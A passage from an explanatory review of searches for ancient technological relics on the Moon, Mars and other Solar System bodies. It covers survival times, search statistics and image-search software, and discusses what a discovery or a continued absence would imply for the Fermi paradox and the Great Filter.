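| Moon, Phobos, Deimos, asteroid Itokawa | about 1 | 40–80 million years |
| Asteroid Eros | 0.3 | 12–24 million years |
| Vesta and Ceres, in the main asteroid belt | 0.03 | 1–2 million years |

The figure for Mercury is the least certain, because daily heating and cooling may also crack rocks there. This effect seems to matter little on the Moon. Apollo 16 astronauts photographed a 20-centimetre rock that had almost no fractures after about 50 million years on a crater rim.

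If a species from Earth left landers on the Moon during the Paleocene-Eocene Thermal Maximum, 56 million years ago, perhaps half of them would still be there. If Venus became uninhabitable 715 million years ago, or Mars 3 billion years ago, almost nothing their inhabitants left in the open on the Moon would remain, unless they survived elsewhere long afterwards. Earth is therefore by far the most likely source of any native relic still standing on the lunar surface.

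A boulder is only a rough stand-in for a machine. Metal tends to bend rather than shatter like rock, but a spacecraft's thin walls are easy to puncture. Wright notes that a wreck might still be recognizable as technology. Large excavations should last longer than equipment. The craters in the 2013 study are 150 to 950 metres wide, and the oldest have survived for 300 million years, although nearly all their boulders are gone. A mine of that size could also survive that long, but it might by then look like an impact crater.

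Buried structures are the most likely to survive, because a few metres of soil would stop the small impacts that do most of the damage. Wright conjectures that settlers would have built underground anyway. If they did, their ruins would also be the hardest to see.

### Icy moons, open space and the Kuiper Belt

Several moons of Jupiter and Saturn have oceans under their ice, and Wright includes icy moons among the places where an earlier technological species could have arisen. Most are poor places to look for old relics, because tides flex and heat their interiors and fresh ice replaces the surface. Jupiter's moon Callisto is an exception, since its surface is still covered in ancient craters.

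The planets' gravity gradually disturbs most orbits of objects left drifting in space, and the pressure of sunlight pushes lightweight objects off course. Wright adds that most of the few stable orbits in the inner Solar System already contain other objects, so an object that stayed in one would eventually be hit. How long an object lasted would depend on its size, mass, shielding and location.

Much of the literature recommends searching the Lagrange points, where the gravity of two bodies lets a spacecraft hold its position with little fuel. But Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu note that the pressure of sunlight would make such an orbit unstable for a 1- to 10-metre object without working engines. Vidal and colleagues favour horseshoe orbits, in which an object circles the Sun in about a year and repeatedly approaches Earth before moving away again. Asteroids usually stay in such orbits for only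 centuries to millennia. Both places are therefore better for finding a visitor's working probe than the debris of a species that died out millions of years ago.

The boulder estimates imply that an object on the surface of Vesta or Ceres, in the asteroid belt, would last only about a thirtieth as long as one on the Moon. Vidal and colleagues correctly say that collisions in the belt are rare, and a spacecraft can cross it with little risk, but the risk accumulates over millions of years.

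Kuiper Belt objects are too cold for a species to have evolved on their surfaces, but Wright thinks that artifacts there might survive long enough for us to find them. Astronomers could look for bodies with an odd colour, shape, brightness or rotation, but telescopes cannot pick out a spacecraft a few metres across at that distance.

### What a failed search is worth

Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu worked out how confident we can be that a region is empty after a search has found nothing. Let $\Theta$ be the prior odds against an artifact, meaning the probability that the region has none divided by the probability that it has one, before anybody looks. Let $s$ be the search fraction, the share of the region examined finely enough to reveal the artifact. If there is one, the search misses it with probability $1-s$. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives the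 probability that the region is empty:

$$P(\text{no artifact}\mid\text{nothing found})=\frac{\Theta}{\Theta+1-s}.$$

With even prior odds, $\Theta=1$ and this becomes $1/(2-s)$. They put $s$ at no more than 0.5 for the Moon, which gives $1/1.5\approx0.67$, and no more than 0.1 for Mars, which gives $1/1.9\approx0.53$. For the asteroid belt, the Kuiper Belt and other remote regions, they put it at no more than 0.001. The last column repeats the calculation with prior odds of 100 to 1 against an artifact.

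| Region | Search fraction | Probability of no artifact, even prior odds | Same, with odds of 100 to 1 against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any region, before a search | 0 | 0.500 | 0.990 |
| Remote regions | 0.001 | 0.500 | 0.990 |
| Mars | 0.1 | 0.526 | 0.991 |
| Moon | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.995 |

The result depends mostly on the prior. Searching a tenth of Mars and finding nothing raises the sceptic's probability that no traces exist there only from 0.990 to 0.991, while the choice between the two priors makes a difference of nearly 0.5. An empty search multiplies the odds by $1/(1-s)$, which is 2 for the Moon, 1.1 for Mars and almost exactly 1 for the remote regions. Moving from even odds to 100 to 1 by searching alone would require examining 99% of a region.

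Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu chose even odds because they had no way to estimate the real ones. But even odds are a strong assumption, since applying them independently to ten regions implies a 99.9% chance that at least one contains an artifact. Their calculation supports the conclusion that searching has barely changed the odds, but it gives no reason to think that an artifact is likely.

The search fractions date from 2011 and apply to probes 1 to 10 metres across in plain view. An industrial species might have left many more objects than one probe. If it left 100 on Mars, scattered at random in the open, a search of a tenth of the planet would have only a $0.9^{100}$ chance, or about 0.003%, of missing them all. But if they are all underground, the search fraction for photographs is close to zero, however many there are. The figure of 0.1 is therefore much too high for the buried ruins that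 Wright has in mind.

### Searching the pictures

Many more images have become available since 2011. Henrique and colleagues count more than two million from the narrow-angle camera on NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter and over 92,000 from HiRISE, a camera orbiting Mars with a best resolution of 30 centimetres per pixel. In 2022 Haqq-Misra and colleagues proposed ruling out any structure larger than 10 metres on the Solar System's solid surfaces, and for this they want images with pixels no larger than 3 metres. The lunar camera easily meets that standard. According to Vidal and colleagues, the sharpest images of Mars, with a resolution of about a metre, cover only 1% of its surface. They give a resolution of 250 metres for Mercury, which is about 80 times too coarse.

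As of 2022, nobody had looked at the vast majority of the lunar images. Lesnikowski and colleagues have developed software to help search them. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress pictures and rebuild them. A network trained on ordinary terrain rebuilds unusual terrain badly, so the software can flag unusual terrain without examples of artifacts. An early version found the Apollo 15 landing site. The 2024 version found the Apollo 17 lander, along with recent impacts and volcanic pits.

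Finding the lander was a useful but easy check, because the lander has stood in the open for only about half a century. We can't infer from it how many older, half-buried objects the software would miss. To set a limit, researchers would need to know the area they had searched, the smallest object they could recognize and the share of planted test objects that the software found. Vidal and colleagues say that the lunar images have not yet been searched systematically, and Henrique and colleagues write that there are still no quantitative limits on surface technosignatures.

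Henrique and colleagues would also train software on satellite pictures of old structures on Earth, such as the Ziggurat of Ur and the Inca terraces in Peru. Archaeologists already find ruins this way. Software trained on human buildings might overlook anything built differently, so they recommend using both methods. The human examples are also thousands of years old at most, much younger than the traces such a search would be looking for.

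### Natural shapes that look artificial

People readily see familiar patterns in random shapes, a tendency called pareidolia. Percival Lowell saw canals on Mars and a pattern like a spider's web on Venus. One explanation is that his telescope was showing him the blood vessels in his own eye. Faulty measurements can also mislead. The idea that Mars's moon Phobos was artificial arose because its orbit seemed to be changing in a way that gravity could not explain. A 1969 analysis traced the anomaly to errors in the data.

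A more recent case is Paracelsus C, a crater on the far side of the Moon. An orbital image of an area about 380 metres wide shows angular structures on the crater floor, and a few writers have suggested they deserve investigation as possible artifacts. Vidal and colleagues think a natural origin is much more likely, since impact fractures, ejected debris or solidified pools of melted rock could all produce such shapes. Sharper images help only up to a point, because at half a metre per pixel a 1-metre probe is two pixels wide, and Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu acknowledge that even a 10-metre satellite and a 10-metre boulder would look similar.

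False alarms would be a problem for any large search. If software wrongly flagged one lunar image in a thousand, it would produce some 2,000 candidates. Researchers would then need a second kind of evidence, such as a spectrum that matches no local mineral or a spot that warms and cools differently from the ground around it. The lunar orbiter already carries an instrument that measures surface temperatures and minerals, and researchers could use its data for a first check.

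### Looking underground

Ground-penetrating radar is the obvious way to look for buried structures. It sends radio pulses into the soil and times the echoes. China's Chang'e 3 rover carried one to study the Moon's subsurface, and Haqq-Misra and colleagues suggest that such data could also constrain the presence of buried artifacts. But a rover surveys only the strip under its track, and this one drove little more than 100 metres. Radar from orbit covers far more ground in less detail. Lava tubes and buried boulders also produce echoes, so identifying the source of a promising echo would probably require drilling or digging.

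Soil samples could reveal machines that impacts destroyed long ago, because the fragments would still be in the ground. *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* proposes examining a cubic metre of lunar soil, using image-recognition software to find unusual grains and laboratory tests to identify them. The Moon has been collecting dust for about 4 billion years, but impacts keep mixing the soil, so a grain's depth would be a poor guide to its age. Finding no artificial dust from other stars would mean that Sun-like stars typically release no more than about a tenth of an Earth mass of durable artificial debris. That limit doesn't apply to a species native to the Solar System, but the sample could contain its debris too.

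An old power source might also be detectable from its chemical traces. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of self-replicating probes in the Solar System*, argues that visiting machines could have built nuclear reactors from lunar materials and left abnormal ratios of thorium to neodymium or barium. A native species could have done the same. A natural reactor like Oklo's is a less likely explanation for such ratios on the Moon, because it needs water and the Moon is extremely dry. Ellery is more pessimistic about asteroids, where he expects the remains of mining and processing to be hard to distinguish from the results of natural processes.

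## What would a discovery, or continued absence, say about the Fermi paradox?

The Fermi paradox is the apparent conflict between the expectation that intelligent life is common in the galaxy and the lack of any sign of it. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked over lunch in 1950 where everybody was, but most of the argument comes from Michael Hart's *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* (1975). Hart started from what he called Fact A: "There are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now." He reasoned that any other civilizations would eventually have developed space travel and colonized the galaxy, as humans have colonized the Earth. Since they are not here, he concluded that they do not exist.

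Hart calculated that colonists spreading outwards at a tenth of the speed of light would cross most of the galaxy in about 650,000 years, or roughly twice that if they paused between voyages. Any civilization that set out more than 2 million years ago has had time to arrive. The galaxy is about 10 billion years old, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the first spacefaring species had appeared only within the last 2 million. Hart didn't think a preference for contemplation or a tendency for aliens to blow themselves up was enough to explain their absence, because the explanation would have to hold for every civilization at every stage of its history.

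Fact A is only about the present, and Hart allows that visitors may have come and gone. He considers a visit 50 million years ago, and replies that we would then need to explain why nobody else came and stayed in all the time since. This reply assumes that colonies are permanent. If colonies can die out, several might have existed on Earth with none left today. To conclude that nobody ever settled here, Hart must also assume that past settlers would have left traces we would have noticed. That is doubtful for settlements much older than 4 million years, since few objects survive that long and the chemical traces can look natural.

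Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, still considers the Fermi paradox's premise safe, arguing that if anybody had taken over the Earth for their own purposes, we would not be here with our evolutionary history intact. This is a convincing argument against a takeover that replaced the planet's life, but a much weaker one against a few towns that lasted 10,000 years.

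### Settlements that die out

In *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect*, Carroll-Nellenback, Frank, Wright et al. (2020) worked out what happens to Hart's argument if settlements have limited lifetimes. They agree with Hart that settlers could spread quickly. Even in ships travelling at 30 kilometres per second, about the speed of present interplanetary probes, settlers would fill the galaxy in about a billion years or less, because the stars' motions would carry settlements around. But they question whether every suitable system would then stay occupied.

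Let $X$ be the share of settleable systems that are settled at a given time. Each settlement lasts an average time $T_s$ and sends out a ship every $T_l$. The launch interval depends on how long a ship takes to build and how long the settlers wait for a suitable star to drift within range. A launch adds a settlement only if the target is empty, which has probability $1-X$, so

$$\frac{dX}{dt}=\frac{X(1-X)}{T_l}-\frac{X}{T_s}.$$

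The first term counts new settlements and the second counts deaths. They balance when

$$X=1-\frac{T_l}{T_s},$$

provided that settlements last longer than the launch interval. If they do not, they die faster than they can reproduce and the galaxy empties. If ships arrive at random, the chance that a particular system stays unsettled for a time $T$ is

$$P(T)=e^{-TX/T_l}.$$

Suppose that settlements last 1 million years and each sends out new settlers every 0.5 million years. Half of the settleable systems are then occupied at any time. The chance that a given system has had no new settlers for 1 million years is $e^{-1}$, or 37%, so an empty Earth would not be surprising. The chance of none for 4 million years is $e^{-4}$, or about 2%.

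In their example, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues assume that 3% of systems are settleable and that settlements last a million years. They find a probability of about 0.1 that Earth has gone unvisited for at least the last million years, which they call "not terribly unlikely". They chose a million years as the horizon because of the length of their simulations, not because geologists would miss anything older. By the same formula, the probability for a horizon of 4 million years would be $0.1^4$, or one in ten thousand.

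The evidence horizon (the age beyond which we couldn't recognize any trace of a past settlement) depends on what the settlers did. We might miss a small camp from 100,000 years ago, but an industry like ours could still be noticeable after several million years. The further back we can look without finding anything, the narrower the range of launch intervals that would keep settlements going in the galaxy yet leave the Solar System empty. If settlements last a million years, a 10% chance of 4 million empty years requires a launch interval of at least about 0.63 million years, but the settlements die out if the interval exceeds 1 million years.

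The simulations suggest that the formula may underestimate the chance of long gaps. In 117 runs, each with 10,000 stars, settlements sometimes survived in clusters where neighbours kept resettling one another, with large empty regions between the clusters. In one such run, a system had about an 89% chance of going a million years without settlers. If Earth is in an empty region, it could have stayed unvisited for far longer than we would expect if settlers arrived at random.

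A more serious difficulty is that the model gives every settlement the same average lifetime and launch rate. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues acknowledge that if these varied, the fastest spreaders would probably dominate the expansion. They would also dominate the steady state if new settlements inherited these traits from the settlements that founded them. If settlements in one lineage of the illustration lasted 10 million years instead of 1 million, that lineage would outcompete the others and occupy 95% of the systems, and the chance of 4 million empty years would fall from 2% to about 0.05%. Hart raised a similar objection to explanations that have to hold for every civilization.

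In the model, a settled galaxy is compatible with an empty Earth, so Hart's strict inference fails. The model doesn't show that a settled galaxy is likely. The paper also mentions a simpler way to avoid Hart's conclusion. If settlers don't regard the Solar System as settleable, perhaps because it already has life, we can infer very little from Earth's emptiness about how many settlers there are.

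### If somebody finds an artifact

Suppose astronauts dig up a machine on the Moon that no human made. If it came from another star, Hart's conclusion is wrong, because another civilization existed and reached the Solar System. If a species from Earth or Mars made it, the machine is not evidence that anyone has traveled between stars. An artifact would therefore not resolve the Fermi paradox until researchers knew where it came from. *NASA and the Search for Technosignatures* (2018), the report of a NASA workshop, includes the same caution as Wright.

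Isotope ratios would be the obvious first test of where the material formed. *Searching the Moon for Extrasolar Material* (2019) proposes comparing the proportions of oxygen's three stable isotopes, along with the ratios of carbon-12 to carbon-13 and nitrogen-14 to nitrogen-15. A large departure from Solar System values would suggest the material formed around another star. Laboratories can measure these ratios in grains less than a thousandth of a millimetre across.

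Non-solar isotope ratios in an obvious machine would be strong evidence of a visitor, since a native species would have had little access to foreign material. Solar ratios would not show whether the machine was native, since a visiting probe that copied itself would have to build from local ore. In a tiny grain, non-solar ratios would be only weak evidence of technology. *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* treats them as a possible sign of artificial origin, but meteorites contain natural grains of stardust, older than the Sun, with very strange isotope ratios. Researchers would also need to find an internal structure that nature does not make.

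Discovering that an earlier technological species arose in the Solar System would make the Fermi paradox somewhat harder to explain. We would know that technology had arisen at least twice in one planetary system, which suggests that it arises elsewhere too, but we would still have no sign of visitors from other systems.

### Several civilizations on one planet

How much harder depends on where the native species came from. Schmidt and Frank approach this through the Drake equation, which estimates the number $N$ of detectable civilizations in the galaxy:

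$$N=R_*\,f_p\,n_e\,f_l\,f_i\,f_c\,L.$$

The first three terms of the Drake equation are the rate at which stars form, the share with planets, and the number of potentially habitable planets per star. The next three are the shares of those planets that develop life, then intelligent life, then detectable technology ($f_c$). $L$ is how long a civilization stays detectable. Schmidt and Frank point out that if several industrial civilizations can arise on one planet, $f_c$ may be greater than one, making it an average number of civilizations per planet rather than a share. Crawford thinks a planet like Earth could in principle support several civilizations, perhaps dozens, over a billion years or more of complex life.

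The direct effect on $N$ is modest. If planets with technology typically produce three civilizations instead of one, $N$ triples, but estimates of the other biological terms differ by many powers of ten. Two technological species on Earth would not show that intelligence evolves easily everywhere, because they would not be independent samples. They would share one origin of life, one oxygen-rich atmosphere and most of their early evolution.

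Suppose that a fraction $a$ of habitable planets develop animals, and that a fraction $q$ of those go on to develop technology. A second technological species on Earth would be good evidence that $q$ is high, but almost no evidence about $a$, because both species depended on the same development of animals. Humans alone are poor evidence even about $q$ because, as Bostrom (2008) explains in *Where Are They?*, every observer finds itself on a planet where intelligence evolved, whether intelligence is common or extremely rare. An extinct second species is not subject to that selection effect, since we could have existed without it.

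What a discovery would tell us about the Fermi paradox also depends on the species' ancestry. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) note in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* that octopuses use tools and solve problems, although their last common ancestor with mammals was presumably a tiny marine worm. A technological mollusc would therefore be more independent of our own case than a technological ape would.

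### The Great Filter

In *The Great Filter*, Hanson (1998) used the lack of visible aliens to reason about humanity's future. He listed nine steps from dead matter to a civilization that spreads across the universe: a suitable star system, reproducing molecules, simple cells, complex cells, sex, multicellular life, tool-using animals with big brains, our present stage, and a "colonization explosion". Since nobody seems to have completed the last step, at least one of the nine must be extremely unlikely, and he called this obstacle the Great Filter. It may be among the steps we have already passed, but if those steps are easy, it is probably still ahead.

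This is why Bostrom hoped that Mars would turn out to be sterile. If life began there independently, the origin of life is probably not the filter. Simple bacteria would be bad news, and more complex fossils would be worse because they would rule out more of the earlier steps. He wrote that the remains of something like a vertebrate would be "by far the worst news ever printed on a newspaper cover".

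His examples do not include a dead technological species, so applying his reasoning to one extends his argument. The result depends on where the species evolved. The table assumes that any life carried between planets was microbial.

| Origin of the species | What would have happened independently at least twice | Evidence of interstellar travel? |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | Technology, and perhaps large brains | No |
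| Mars or Venus, from microbes shared with Earth | Complex cells and everything after them | No |
| Mars or Venus, with its own origin of life | Every step from reproducing molecules to technology | No |
| Another star | Probably every step from reproducing molecules to technology | Yes |

Hanson notes that if life spread between Earth and Mars, we would learn little from finding simple cells on Mars. But we would still learn a lot from finding a technological species there, even if it descended from Earth microbes, because all its later evolution would have been separate. We would learn less from an earlier technological species on Earth, since every step up to animals could still be a filter.

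A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose someone is 99% confident that the filter is behind us. They put the chance of a second planet in the Solar System independently producing technology at one in a billion if the filter is behind us, and one in a hundred if it is ahead. Finding such a species would multiply the odds in favour of a filter ahead by 10 million, turning 99 to 1 against into about 100,000 to 1 in favour.

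Even then, a filter ahead would not have to mean extinction. Hanson considers the possibility that interstellar travel is effectively impossible, in which case humanity could survive for a very long time within the Solar System. A dead species would be more worrying if researchers could show that it had destroyed itself, but it would be only one case. If an asteroid had killed it, its extinction would not explain why nobody else has filled the galaxy.

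### Were the steps hard?

The view that the filter is behind us draws on the hard-steps model, which the physicist Brandon Carter proposed in 1983. A hard step is an evolutionary transition that is unlikely to happen within a planet's habitable lifetime. Humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's 10-billion-year life. Carter saw no reason for the time evolution takes to match the Sun's lifetime, and concluded that intelligence typically takes much longer to evolve than a star lasts. It would therefore evolve on very few planets, and tend to appear late in their habitable lifetimes.

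Hanson explains the statistics with the example of someone who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, where the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. Among the rare people who succeed, the last three locks take about 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours, although the fifth is 100 times harder than the third. In the same way, hard steps should appear at roughly even intervals on a planet that completed them all, however hard each one was. The major transitions in Earth's history are spaced roughly like that, but we can't tell from their timing whether a step was merely hard or almost impossible.

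Mills and colleagues, who include Frank and Wright, doubt that there were any hard steps. They consider the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals, and humans. People think these were improbable largely because each seems to have happened only once. But an innovation might have happened several times and left only one surviving line. Alternatively, the first organisms to have it might have taken over the available habitats, or changed the planet so much that no others could evolve it.

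An amoeba called *Paulinella chromatophora* illustrates how evidence of a repeated evolutionary innovation could be lost. The ancestors of algae and plants acquired their photosynthetic structures by absorbing bacteria more than a billion years ago, and biologists long regarded this as a unique event. *Paulinella*'s ancestors did much the same only 90–140 million years ago. Biologists know of just three photosynthetic species in its group, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If those three had lived and died out before the first animals, nobody today could tell that the innovation had happened twice.

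They attribute the late arrival of humans to the slow rise of atmospheric oxygen. People need at least 53–59% of the present level to live somewhere permanently, and an open fire needs about 88%. The air has reliably met both requirements only for about the last 400 million years, or 9% of Earth's history. If so, any earlier industry on Earth that depended on fire almost certainly falls within the period that Schmidt and Frank examined.

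Mills and colleagues also apply the point about lost evidence to technology. They cite the Silurian hypothesis to argue that we should not assume humans are unique, since evidence of an earlier industrial civilization might be missing or hard to recognize. That is a fair reason not to treat human technology as a proven one-off, but it is not evidence of an earlier civilization. *Paulinella* is a stronger case because biologists have found it. They say that they have not falsified the hard-steps model, and they propose testing their alternative by looking at the atmospheres of Earth-like planets, where oxygen should be common if there are no hard steps.

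*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) says that this criticism has reduced the impact of "grabby aliens", a later model by Hanson and others that relies on hard steps. But Mills and colleagues go too far in saying that the Great Filter depends on the hard-steps model. Hanson infers the filter from the absence of visible colonization, and if the past steps were easy, his reasoning puts the filter ahead of us. To avoid that conclusion, one also has to explain the absence. The settlement model might do so for Earth and our own galaxy. It does less to explain Hanson's further observation that other galaxies look natural too, since erosion on Earth could not have hidden the rebuilding of whole galaxies.

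### What absence supports

Finding nothing is much weaker evidence than a discovery would be. In the invented example above, a perfect search that found no second technological species would shift the odds towards a filter behind us by only about 1%, because such a species was unlikely on either view. If only a tenth of such species left traces we could find, the shift would be about 0.1%. *Observational Constraints on the Great Filter* (2020) adds that even a lifeless Solar System, which would suggest an early filter, would not rule out another one later.

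Absence is stronger evidence against visitors, because some theories predict that they should be here. In the settlement illustration, certainty that nobody had settled on Earth in the last 100,000 years would favour an empty galaxy over the half-settled one by only 1.1 to 1. A million years without settlers would raise the ratio to 2.7 to 1, and 4 million would raise it to about 55 to 1. If we had initially thought the half-settled galaxy 100 times as likely as the empty one, it would still be slightly more likely after 4 million years without settlers.

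We could eventually learn more from the absence of artifacts than from the absence of radio signals. Crawford considers a very optimistic case in which one technological species arises in the galaxy every year and lasts 1,000 years. Only about 1,000 would exist now, probably too far away for us to have heard them, but some 10 billion would have existed over the galaxy's history. A radio search can detect only those whose signals are reaching us now, whereas a surviving artifact could come from any that visited in the past 4.5 billion years. But the search for artifacts has barely begun, so Vidal and colleagues reject the inference that we are alone.
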